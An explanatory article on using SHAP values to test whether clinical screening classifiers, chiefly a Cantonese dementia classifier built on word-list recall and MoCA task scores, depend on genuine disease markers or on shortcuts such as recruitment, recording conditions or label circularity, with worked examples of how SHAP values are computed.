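# Using SHAP to test whether a clinical screening classifier relies on disease markers or on shortcuts

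## What the check is for, and a dementia classifier that passed it

A screening classifier is a model that sorts people into likely affected and likely unaffected, so that a clinic can decide who needs a full assessment. Its inputs, such as a test score or years of education, are called features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction among the features, giving each a positive share if it raised the predicted risk and a negative share if it lowered it. A SHAP ranking orders the features by the average size of their shares over a group of patients, largest first.

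Developers of clinical models use this ranking to check what a model has learned. They hope to find a marker at the top, meaning a measurement that clinical research has tied to the disease, rather than a shortcut. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the study data for some reason other than the disease, so it may fail elsewhere.

Researchers build classifiers to screen for dementia and use SHAP to check them. Clinicians mostly screen for Alzheimer's disease in person, and *On the Within-class Variation Issue in Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Kang, Han, et al., 2024) presents automatic detection from speech as a cheaper method that could reach more people. The paper also points out that a yes-or-no label is coarse, because people with the same diagnosis range from mild to severe impairment. The label doesn't specify what makes someone affected, so a classifier can rely on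 any difference between the two groups.

### Why held-out accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which comes from participants they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the held-out participants come from the same study. If an accident of recruitment or equipment links a feature to the diagnosis in the training group, it does so in the held-out group too.

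Suppose a study tests 100 patients from a memory clinic and 100 healthy volunteers, and 85 of the patients come in the morning while 85 of the volunteers come in the afternoon. A model that uses only the hour of the appointment, and labels morning visitors as affected and afternoon visitors as healthy, is right 170 times out of 200. It will also be right about 85% of the time on a random held-out fifth of the same study. A second model that uses a memory test might also reach 85%, so accuracy on this study would not distinguish the two. But in a clinic where equal numbers of patients and healthy people come at every hour, the first model's accuracy would fall to 50%.

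Real shortcuts are often this simple. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) lists several that researchers have found in models for medical images: the type of scanner, text markers on X-rays, chest drains, and surgeons' ink marks on skin.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, went further by controlling the strength of a shortcut. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The researchers' images came from two devices of the same model and covered 295 people, 153 with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, here in the legs) and 142 healthy. Each device left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors. Even after the researchers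 corrected these faults, a neural network could tell from a full image which device had produced it, with an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

Bender and colleagues then drew training sets of 96 people in which device and disease were correlated to a chosen degree. In one version, three quarters of the patients came from one device and three quarters of the healthy people from the other. A network trained on that version did well on test data with the same imbalance, and steadily worse as the imbalance shrank and then reversed. A network trained without any imbalance performed about equally well on all the test data. Because they set the imbalance by resampling, the experiment doesn't show how common such imbalances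 are in practice. But bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, which in these training sets means 30 of the 48 patients on one device and 18 on the other. A small study with two sites could have that much imbalance by chance.

### The asthma rule

The classic medical example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight. Another model was less accurate but produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying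 from pneumonia.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the researchers found the rule suspicious and took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. These patients also probably sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. The care worked so well that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

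Testing on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule. But using it to decide who could go home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that made the rule true. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but as a single visible weight that they could change. They could also have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but they rejected the network because they had no way to find out what else in it needed correcting.

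There probably was another shortcut. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The old rule-based model had no rule about chest pain, so reading it had revealed one shortcut but not this one.

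Whether a classifier relies on a shortcut depends partly on its intended use. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should let asthma lower the forecast, because patients with asthma die less often under that care. The same pattern is an error in a model that decides who receives the care.

### Episodic memory and delayed recall

In dementia screening, the marker developers most want a classifier to rely on is episodic memory, which is memory for particular events or learned material, such as what someone ate this morning or a list of words they heard a while ago. Knowing what a camel is isn't episodic memory, because that knowledge isn't tied to a particular occasion.

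Psychologists usually test episodic memory with a word list or a short story. The Hong Kong List Learning Test, for example, uses 16 words from four categories. The examiner reads the list aloud three times, and each time the person repeats as many words as possible. The examiner asks for the words again ten minutes later, without warning, and once more after 30 minutes. These later trials measure delayed recall. Someone can repeat a word straight away by holding it in mind for a few seconds, but after a delay they have to retrieve it from long-term memory.

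*Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical research in which rapid forgetting over these intervals separated people with mild Alzheimer's disease from healthy older people better than any other measure. This is the reason to treat delayed recall as a marker. The paper's own classifier is a good example of the check in use.

### A classifier for Cantonese speakers

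Kang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong designed their system to avoid shortcuts. Most earlier systems learned to predict a diagnosis directly from a transcript or recording, and other researchers had found that some relied on cues unrelated to illness. The Hong Kong system first scores standard clinical tests, much as a clinician would, then passes only those scores and some background information to the classifier.

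The data come from sessions of about 90 minutes in which clinicians guided 1,063 adults aged 60 or over through cognitive tests. The study uses the 402 manually transcribed sessions, with 334 participants for training and 68 for testing. Professional assessors had labelled each participant as "AD-risk" or a healthy control. The paper does not state what the assessors based these labels on, and the sessions included the two main tests that feed the classifier, one of which is the word-list test.

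A related corpus from the same group has a clearer label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Neurocognitive Disorders through Analyses of Topic Evolution and Cross-modal Consistency* that a specialist graded each person from 0 to 4 in a neurological assessment, and grades of 2 and above counted as affected. The affected speakers were on average five years older than the healthy ones (76 against 71), a difference a classifier could exploit. Kang and colleagues describe age and education in their own data as balanced between the groups.

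Besides the word list, the classifier uses six spoken tasks from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a widely used 30-point screening test. It leaves out the tasks that require drawing and the MoCA's own five-word memory task.

| Task | What the person does | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, 10-minute delay | Recalls the 16 words | 16 |
| Word list, 30-minute delay | Recalls the 16 words again | 16 |
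| Picture naming | Names three animals in pictures | 3 |
| Digit span | Repeats digits forwards, then backwards | 2 |
| Serial subtraction | Keeps subtracting 7, starting from 100 | 3 |
| Sentence repetition | Repeats two sentences word for word | 2 |
| Animal fluency | Names as many animals as possible in a minute | 1 |
| Abstraction | Explains what two things have in common, such as a train and a bicycle | 2 |

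For each task, an "examiner" agent, a large language model with instructions for that task, reads the transcript and picks out the items that count, such as valid animal names without repeats. An ordinary computer program then counts them. A second agent compares the result with the transcript and returns it if something is wrong, up to three times. On the two recall trials, the system's score matched the human score exactly for 94.1% and 92.6% of participants. Weighted average agreement for the MoCA tasks was 90.5%, with serial subtraction and abstraction lowest at about 82%. When the language model did the counting instead of the program, agreement on the recall trials fell to 27.9% and 23.5%.

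Kang and colleagues derive 20 features from these scores. Twelve come from the MoCA tasks. The other eight come from the word list and overlap a good deal. They are the number of words recalled at each delay, the same results standardised against Hong Kong norms for age and education, the differences between the two delays, and a measure of semantic clustering (recalling words from the same category together). The paper's list of features omits years of education, but the SHAP results include it, so the classifier must have received it too.

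The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. It uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a measure of similarity between people that allows the boundary to curve. Because the boundary can curve, no feature has a fixed weight, and nobody can read the model the way the pneumonia team read their logistic regression. The study therefore uses SHAP.

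The SVM was 85.3% accurate on the 68 test participants. Of the people it flagged, 85.7% had the AD-risk label (precision), and it flagged 72.0% of the people with that label (sensitivity). These percentages fit 58 correct answers out of 68, with 18 of the 25 at-risk people flagged and three false alarms. Labelling everyone healthy would have been 63% accurate.

The SVM was right for 58 of 68 people, a sample small enough that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75% to 92%. The best of the older-style systems in the comparison, which used the language model BERT on the transcripts, got 79.4%, or four fewer people. A fixed clinical rule did nearly as well as the SVM without any training. It flagged anyone whose MoCA score fell below the 16th percentile for their age and education, or whose delayed recall was more than one standard deviation below the norm, and it was right for 82.4%,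 or two fewer people than the SVM. The test scores are therefore clearly informative about the label, but these results don't show how the SVM combines them, which is what SHAP is used to examine.

### The SHAP result and the conclusion drawn from it

The word-list features, including the number of words recalled after ten minutes, have the largest SHAP values. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with the clinical consensus that episodic memory is an effective early marker. Picture naming and serial subtraction come next, which they also expected because they regard language and attention as secondary signs.

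More years of schooling lower the predicted risk. Education is not a symptom, but the authors find its role reasonable for two reasons. One is cognitive reserve, the idea that educated people can keep functioning longer as the disease advances. The other is that clinicians already adjust their cut-off scores for schooling.

Sentence repetition and semantic clustering have little influence. For sentence repetition, the authors suspect a ceiling effect, in which scores hardly vary because nearly everyone does well. Noise could also be a reason, since they report that clinical assessors and annotators often disagreed about pronunciation on this task. For semantic clustering, they hypothesize that the number of words recalled masks its effect by already providing the information clustering could add.

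The paper's conclusion rests on this ranking. Kang and colleagues write that the scores capture "genuine cognitive constructs rather than statistical shortcuts" because the most influential features match established markers of early Alzheimer's disease. A construct here is the mental faculty behind a test score, such as memory or attention. Taken literally, this is a claim about the scores, and it is easy to accept without SHAP because the word list is a standard memory test and the system's counts agree with human counts more than nine times in ten. SHAP describes the classifier, so for the SHAP result to rule out shortcuts, the claim has to be that the classifier tells the two groups apart by the disease.

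The reasoning is that delayed recall has the largest SHAP values, so the classifier relies on it more than on anything else. Delayed recall is a marker of Alzheimer's disease, so on this reasoning the classifier relies on the disease and not on a shortcut, and its accuracy should hold up in another clinic.

Each of those steps needs its own argument, and the pneumonia data are one reason why. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 correctly predicted higher risk with age, cancer, and high levels of blood urea nitrogen, which can be a sign of kidney damage. A doctor who checked only those features would have been satisfied, even though the same model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

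## Before computing anything: sorting the inputs into markers and possible shortcuts

Developers should decide which features are disease markers, and write the decision down, before they compute any SHAP values. They can learn something from a SHAP ranking only if a different ranking would have worried them. That is hard to ensure once they have seen the result, because they can find a clinical reason for nearly any ranking. For example, they could attribute a high rank for education to cognitive reserve, or a low rank to well-balanced study groups.

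Writing down an expected direction for education would have exposed a conflict in how Kang and colleagues interpreted the Hong Kong dementia classifier. More schooling lowered its predicted risk, and they accepted this partly because clinicians adjust cut-off scores for schooling. But a classifier that adjusted as clinicians do would predict a higher risk for the more educated of two people with the same score. In the norms Kang and colleagues use for the six MoCA tasks, the median total for people aged 65 to 69 with at most three years of schooling is 9.1 points out of 13. For people of the same age with more than 12 years of schooling, 9.1 is the 2nd percentile, so a total that is typical of the first group would be a warning sign in the second. Cognitive reserve may still explain the classifier's result, but the adjusted cut-offs don't support it.

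### What to record for each feature

For each feature, the developers record which ability or process it measures, what clinical evidence ties it to the disease, and whether a higher value should raise or lower the predicted risk. They also record every way the feature could predict the label for reasons other than the disease. These possible shortcuts usually involve the site, the recording device, the examiner, the participant's language, schooling and hearing, or the order of the tests. A clinician who has not seen the model's output is the best person to judge the clinical evidence.

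A route of this kind usually needs two links, one between the suspected factor and an input, and one between the factor and the label. For example, poor hearing lowers scores on a word list that an examiner reads aloud, but it helps a classifier predict the label only if it is more common in one group than in the other. Developers can often check the second link with a table of the suspected factor against the label.

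Recruitment is a common source of such differences. In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) trained speech classifiers on people from across the United Kingdom. Of the 465 healthy people in the training data, only 9 came through clinics, and the rest came through volunteer websites, social media and similar sources. Of the 115 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (MCI, a measurable decline milder than dementia), 27 came through clinics. The healthy group was also younger, averaging 66 years, against 69 for MCI and 72 for dementia. Any feature that varies with age or with how people joined the study would predict these labels to some extent. The team tested the classifiers on 150 other people who had all come through clinics, so the recruitment route could not help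 the classifiers in the test.

The table below sorts the 21 known features of the Hong Kong classifier, including years of education. The abilities it lists mostly come from Kang and colleagues' description of the tests. The last column lists possible shortcuts to investigate, most of which nobody has shown to be a problem in this study.

| Feature | What it measures | Standing as a marker | Expected direction | Routes other than the disease |
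|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled after 10 and 30 minutes (2 features) | Episodic memory | Strong | More words, lower risk | Hearing, depression, fatigue, effort, words missing from the transcript |
| The same scores standardised for age and schooling (2) | Episodic memory relative to peers | Strong | Higher score, lower risk | As above, plus norms that don't fit the participants |
| Difference between the two delays, in words and in standardised scores (2) | Forgetting between 10 and 30 minutes | Strong in principle, unreliable at low scores | More forgetting, higher risk | Too few words left to forget |
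| Semantic clustering at each delay (2) | Use of categories to organise memory | Uncertain | More clustering, lower risk | Schooling, number of words recalled |
| Animal fluency, as a count and as a pass mark (2) | Word retrieval, executive function (planning and control) | Secondary | More animals, lower risk | Vocabulary, schooling, slow speech |
| Serial subtraction (1) | Attention, working memory, arithmetic | Secondary | Higher score, lower risk | Schooling, scoring errors |
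| Digit span forwards, backwards and in total (3) | Attention, working memory | Secondary | Higher score, lower risk | Hearing, fatigue |
| Picture naming (1) | Naming, knowledge of objects | Secondary | Higher score, lower risk | Eyesight, unfamiliar animals |
| Sentence repetition, two items and total (3) | Language, working memory | Secondary | Higher score, lower risk | Hearing, accent, the examiner's view of pronunciation |
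| Abstraction, two items (2) | Reasoning about concepts | Secondary | Higher score, lower risk | Schooling, the examiner's strictness |
| Years of education (1) | Background, not an ability | Not a marker | Disputed: reserve suggests lower risk, score adjustment higher | Recruitment, practice with tests |

The features don't divide neatly into markers and shortcuts. The recall scores are the best markers available, but many things besides the disease can change them.

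The differences in recall between the two delays can understate forgetting in people who recall few words at the first delay, even though they seem to be the most direct measure of it. In one of the paper's sample reports, a participant with moderate memory impairment recalled two words after ten minutes and one after 30, a loss of only one word. A healthy participant in another report recalled seven words both times. A classifier that relied on this difference alone could easily miss the people with the worst memories.

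The standardised scores are also a possible shortcut because the classifier receives them alongside the raw word counts. The same number of words gives a different standardised score depending on a person's age and schooling, so the two together carry some information about age, even though age is not on the paper's list of features. If age differed between the groups, the classifier could exploit the difference through two features that both appear to measure memory.

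### The evidence for delayed recall

Kang and colleagues take their word-list test from a 2003 study by Au, Chan and Chiu of verbal learning in Alzheimer's dementia. In its favour, they cite a clinical finding about the rate of forgetting. But the number of words a person recalls after ten minutes also depends on how many they learned. Someone who learned five words and remembered them all gets the same score as someone who learned twelve and forgot seven. The full test can distinguish these two people because it includes three learning trials and a recognition test, in which the person picks out the 16 words from a list that also contains 16 others, but the classifier receives neither of these results.

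*Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores* covers a related test, Logical Memory, in a much larger sample of 23,438 people from the database of the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center. In this test, people retell a short story after a delay. People with normal cognition scored 12.2 points on average, those with MCI 6.9, and those with Alzheimer's dementia 1.8. Average delayed recall is therefore already much lower before dementia begins.

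The recall score is less useful for deciding about an individual at that stage. In *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores*, a cut-off of fewer than 6 points separated normal cognition from Alzheimer's dementia with an AUROC of 0.92. For a single cut-off, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of unaffected people the test correctly clears). The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of general cognition, reached 0.85 on the same comparison with a cut-off of 24. But the recall cut-off reached only 0.67 in separating normal cognition from MCI, and an MMSE cut-off of 26 reached only 0.63. One drug trial's age-specific cut-offs reached at most 0.72. These figures could also be too high, because a clinician who has seen a low recall score is more likely to diagnose impairment.

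Delayed recall also falls for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's disease. *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker* (2025) warns that mood disorders and fatigue can affect cognitive tests, and that examiners often score the same performance differently. Fatigue is plausible in the Hong Kong sessions, which lasted about 90 minutes.

Depression is hard to exclude because it often accompanies cognitive decline. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) followed older Koreans with MCI over three years. In 41 of 209 yearly assessments, about a fifth, the participant scored above the threshold for depression. When a participant who scored above that threshold recalls few words, the recall score alone doesn't show how much of the poor recall comes from depression.

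Poor hearing and low effort can also lower the score. The Hong Kong study admitted only people who could hear well enough to complete the tests, with hearing aids if necessary. This rules out severe hearing loss, but someone with milder loss could still miss a word or two out of 16. A person who gives up after recalling three words gets the same score as one who has forgotten the other 13.

### Shortcuts that are missing from the list of features

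Sorting the features helps only with shortcuts that at least one feature represents. Lin and Fukuyama (2025) explain in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* that a person's SHAP values add up to the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP therefore divides the whole difference among the features the model received and attributes none of it to anything else.

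Background noise in a recording is one possible shortcut. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), researchers looked for it by splitting recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. A classifier that can pick out patients from the silent parts must be using something other than their words, such as the sound of the room. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) To reduce this risk, the Hong Kong group removed background noise and evened out the volume in the recordings for *Detecting Neurocognitive Disorders through Analyses of Topic Evolution and Cross-modal Consistency*.

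Kang and colleagues' classifier receives only test scores and schooling, not the audio, so it can't respond directly to the sound of a room. But recording noise could still have changed the test scores. SHAP ranks only the classifier's inputs, so the absence of "recording noise" from the ranking isn't evidence that noise had no effect.

### Shortcuts inside a good feature

In an invented example, two people each recall 8 of the 16 words. The transcript contains all eight for the person tested in a quiet university office but misses two for the person tested in a busy memory clinic, so the classifier receives scores of 8 and 6. If most of the affected participants come from the clinic, the missing words help the classifier predict the label, and SHAP attributes that help to delayed recall.

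Missing words are a common transcription error. *Impact of ASR on Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2019) examined automatic speech recognition errors in recordings of people describing a picture. In one collection, deleted words made up 54% of the errors for healthy speakers and 57% for speakers with Alzheimer's disease. In a second collection the share was below 25%, so the problem varies between sets of recordings. Deletions are especially harmful in a recall test, because every word is worth a point.

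In *Integrated and Enhanced Pipeline System to Support Spoken Language Analytics* (2023), Meng, Mak and colleagues adapted a speech recogniser to recordings of older Cantonese speakers taking cognitive tests, and it still got 16% of the characters wrong. They also tested a dementia classifier that reads transcripts. In its best run on 46 participants, it was 80.4% accurate with human transcripts and 69.6% accurate with automatic ones, and the number of affected people it detected fell from 22 to 15 of the 24. The classifier used whole answers rather than counts of recalled words, so these figures don't transfer directly to test scores. Meng and colleagues also mention research in which the difference in recognition accuracy between healthy and affected speakers helped to detect the disease. Recognition accuracy could become a shortcut in any clinic that uses different recording equipment.

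Kang and colleagues avoided most of this by using human transcripts. Their automated scoring of the recall tests was off by only 0.07 words on average, too little to explain the influence of delayed recall. Serial subtraction was harder to score. In one session, the language model acting as examiner made up several answers. The verifying model rejected them, and the final count included only 93 and 84, omitting other numbers the participant had said. Hesitant, repetitive speech seems likely to cause more of these errors, and it may be more common among affected people. To check, the team would need to compare scoring errors between the two groups. They would need to do so again before switching to automatic transcripts, which would change what the recall features measure.

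### When the tests also decide the label

A model can also rank a marker first because the people who made the diagnoses used the same test results that the model receives as features. This is called label circularity.

Some studies define the label entirely by a test. *CAtCh* (2025) gave the MoCA to 157 patients at primary care practices in Chicago and labelled as impaired anyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the norm for their age and education. It then tried to detect impairment from a separate task in which patients described a picture. A model trained on the MoCA answers could have reached almost perfect accuracy just by relearning the cut-off.

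Labels built from test scores can still be useful. Pahar and colleagues used scores on memory and other tests to relabel participants whose diagnoses no clinician had verified. Their classifiers, which work from transcripts of conversation, then agreed better with the clinical diagnoses of the 150 test participants, and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Giving the classifier those same memory scores as features would be circular.

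The overlap is partial in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large US cohort that many of these studies use. According to ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts*, diagnosis is based on the MMSE, the delayed part of Logical Memory, clinicians' judgement, and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), in which a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then rates six areas of thinking and daily life. ADNI's *Study Cohort Information* says the cognitively unimpaired group must have a CDR of zero, both overall and for memory. The Logical Memory cut-off depends on schooling. With 16 or more years of education, a score of 9 or above counts as normal, and 8 or below fits a diagnosis of MCI. For several years ADNI also used Logical Memory to divide MCI into early and late stages.

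A model trained on these tests will therefore tend to reconstruct the rules. Lin and Fukuyama gave 39 ADNI features to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and it assigned people to the three diagnostic groups with 93% accuracy. The CDR total had by far the largest SHAP values, followed by delayed Logical Memory, the MMSE and a composite of several cognitive tests. Logical Memory mattered most for distinguishing normal cognition from MCI, where ADNI applies its cut-off. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) compared three kinds of classifier on ADNI data, and the CDR ranked first in all three. This agreement adds little, since any competent model would find a feature that helped to define the groups.

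*Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers, Clinical Assessments* (2026) warns that any model trained on the MMSE, the CDR and a questionnaire about daily activities is circular in ADNI, and it tests blood markers and genetic features separately. The model in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) instead relied on the volume of brain regions involved in memory, on brain scans, and on the proteins amyloid and tau for its diagnoses. None of these appear in ADNI's criteria, and the model still reached an AUROC of 0.935. A high rank for those features is better evidence that a model has learned something about the disease than a high rank for the MMSE or the CDR.

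*STEP-PD* (Islam, Templeton and colleagues, 2026) shows circularity even more clearly. Its model was trained to separate mild Parkinson's disease from moderate or severe disease. The labels came from a staging scale that examiners complete as part of a standard movement examination, and the scores from that examination were also among the features. The boundary between the two groups is roughly the point at which patients lose their balance easily, and the balance item had an average SHAP value of 10.71, compared with 1.24 for the next feature, walking. The model had largely recovered the definition of the groups, although its reliance on balance looks clinically ideal. Islam and colleagues caution that the features and the label may overlap. They removed one question because it could reveal the diagnosis, but kept another about taking too much Parkinson's medication, which healthy people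 don't take. That question ranked third for separating healthy people from those with moderate or severe disease.

Circularity can also inflate accuracy. The diagnostic groups in OASIS-2, a public collection of brain scans and clinical data, derive from the CDR. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status*, Ghiasi, Falck and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier studies of OASIS-2, some of which had included the CDR as a feature and reported accuracies of up to 99%. Ghiasi and colleagues removed the CDR and kept each person's visits together in either the training or the test data. Their best accuracy was 69.7%. Because they made both changes at once, the drop doesn't show how much the CDR alone contributed. One earlier study that included the CDR had also reached only 70%.

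Kang and colleagues don't specify which tests their assessors saw, so it is unclear whether the Hong Kong classifier has this problem. The earlier paper by Meng and colleagues describes a Cantonese corpus with the same entry requirements, session length and main tests, in which clinicians classified each participant "based on the speech recording of the cognitive tests". Kang and colleagues' 402 sessions seem likely to belong to that corpus. If they do, the assessors probably heard the word-list test before they chose a label. However, the group's rabbit-story paper refers to a specialist neurological assessment, which may have drawn on other evidence. The fixed clinical rule, which uses only the test scores, agreed with 82.4% of the test labels. That is too low for the labels to be a copy of the rule, but assessors who relied heavily on the same tests could have produced it.

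The team could partly answer the question by reporting what the assessors saw. They could also check the classifier against labels that don't depend on these tests, such as brain scans for amyloid. Until then, delayed recall may have large SHAP values because it reflects the disease, because it shaped the diagnosis, or both. The difference matters for someone whose recall is low because of depression. If the assessors labelled that person "AD-risk" because of the low score, the classifier would be marked correct for making the same mistake.

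## Computing the SHAP values

Once the developers have written down which features should matter, they can compute the SHAP values. The calculation starts with the model's output when all of a patient's features are unknown. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. The change from revealing one feature usually depends on which others are already known, so the calculation covers every possible order. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all orders.

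The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this method in 1953 as a way for players who win something together to divide it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on it. For a model with a set F of M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

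Here S is any set of features that excludes feature i (a "coalition" in game theory), |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the model's output from revealing feature i after the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

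### An example with two features

In an invented screening classifier, L is 1 for a person with low delayed recall and 0 for anyone else, and N is 1 for a person who names pictures poorly. The output is

$$f = -1 + 2L + N + L \cdot N$$

in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the person is affected. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and higher values to a higher probability. The patient has both problems. Unknown features take their values from a reference patient who has neither.

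| Known features | L, N | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | -1 | 0.27 |
| Recall | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Naming | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

If recall comes first, it adds 2 to the log-odds, raising them from -1 to 1, and naming then adds another 2. If naming comes first, it adds 1 and recall then adds 3. Recall therefore gets (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5, and naming gets (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. The L·N term adds 1 only when both problems are present, and SHAP splits that 1 equally between them.

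The two values add up to 4, which is the difference between the patient's output of 3 and the reference output of -1. The same rule holds for any number of features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

where $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is unknown. Shapley showed that only one method of division obeys this sum rule and three others. Features that make the same difference to every coalition get equal values (symmetry), a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate values.

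Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list of three properties. The first, local accuracy, is the sum rule. The second, missingness, gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. The third, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its SHAP value can't fall. They claimed that these properties allow only one method, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proved that symmetry is also necessary. Without symmetry, a method could always reveal the features in the same order. In the example, always revealing naming first would give recall 3 and naming 1. Those values also add up to 4, so a correct total doesn't prove that the shares are right.

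The reference patient matters just as much. If the reference is instead someone with low recall and normal naming, the output is 1 both before and after recall is known, because the patient and the reference have the same recall. Revealing naming raises it to 3 in either order. Recall therefore gets 0 and naming gets 2, so memory no longer appears in the explanation, even though the model and the patient are the same.

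The model may use a feature whose SHAP value is zero. SHAP explains the difference between the predictions for a patient and a reference person, and a feature that has the same value for both can't account for any of that difference.

### Exact and approximate explainers

An explainer is the algorithm that computes or estimates SHAP values. The example needed only four coalitions, but the 21 known features of the Hong Kong classifier form 2^21, or 2,097,152. If an explainer filled in the features outside each coalition with values from each of the 334 training participants, it would run the model about 700 million times to explain one patient.

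Exact calculation is best when there are few features, because it has no sampling error. The R package *kernelshap* does this by default for up to eight features, which form 256 coalitions. The Hong Kong team could get down to eight groups by treating the eight word-list features as one group, each of the six MoCA tasks as another, and education as the last. They could no longer rank features within a group, but could still compare memory with education.

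For models built from decision trees, developers can compute exact SHAP values without any grouping. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm, usually called TreeSHAP, that uses the structure of the trees to avoid evaluating every coalition. They estimated that a general-purpose explainer would need almost two days of processor time for their data on 3,939 kidney patients, and that its results would still contain sampling noise. TreeSHAP is the obvious choice for XGBoost or a random forest (a model that averages many trees), but it doesn't work on support vector machines.

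KernelSHAP works with any model. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions, then fits a weighted linear regression that uses indicators of which features are known to predict the model's output. The regression coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Coalitions with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. Lundberg and Lee found that this method reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders.

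A permutation explainer also works with any model and follows the definition more directly. It draws random feature orders, reveals the features one at a time in each order, and averages the change in the model's output when each feature is revealed. With 21 features, one order requires evaluating 22 coalitions, including the empty one. The main advantage is that the spread between orders shows how uncertain the average is.

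Developers can't use the sum rule to check whether either method has drawn enough samples, because the changes along any single order already add up to the right total and KernelSHAP forces its estimates to do so. Checking the sum can still catch other mistakes, such as comparing SHAP values in log-odds with a prediction in probabilities.

### Background data

Explainers usually replace the single reference patient with a set of reference patients, called the background data, and average the results. In the invented example, if half the reference patients have neither problem and half have only low recall, recall gets a SHAP value of 1.25 and naming gets 1.75. Naming gets the larger value if more than a third of the reference patients have only low recall and the rest have neither problem.

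Real memory scores differ enough between groups for the choice of background to matter. *TrajLift* (2026) reports that, on the same Hong Kong word list, people without a neurocognitive disorder recalled an average of 6.8 of the 16 words after ten minutes, and people with one recalled 3.2. Suppose a linear model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each word a person fails to recall (an invented weight). Someone who recalls three words then gets a SHAP value for recall of 1.9 against a healthy background and 0.1 against a background of patients.

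*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a model adds a cholesterol measurement to a blood sugar measurement. A patient who scores 0 on both gets a SHAP value of -0.5 for cholesterol and -1.5 for blood sugar, because the population averages are 0.5 and 1.5. Blood sugar therefore appears three times as important as cholesterol, even though the model weights them equally.

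The background data should fit the clinical question. A background of healthy people helps explain why a patient's prediction differs from a healthy person's. A background of affected people can help explain why one patient's predicted risk is higher than another's. To check a screening classifier, developers should usually choose people like those who will attend the clinic, since the classifier has to tell those people apart.

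The background data must also include different values of any feature suspected of being a shortcut. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a model that uses a patient's sex, but sex gets a SHAP value of zero because everyone in the population is male. Similarly, a feature that records the clinic would get zero if all the patients and background data came from one clinic. Developers who suspect that a model uses the site or recording device as a shortcut should include every site and device in the background.

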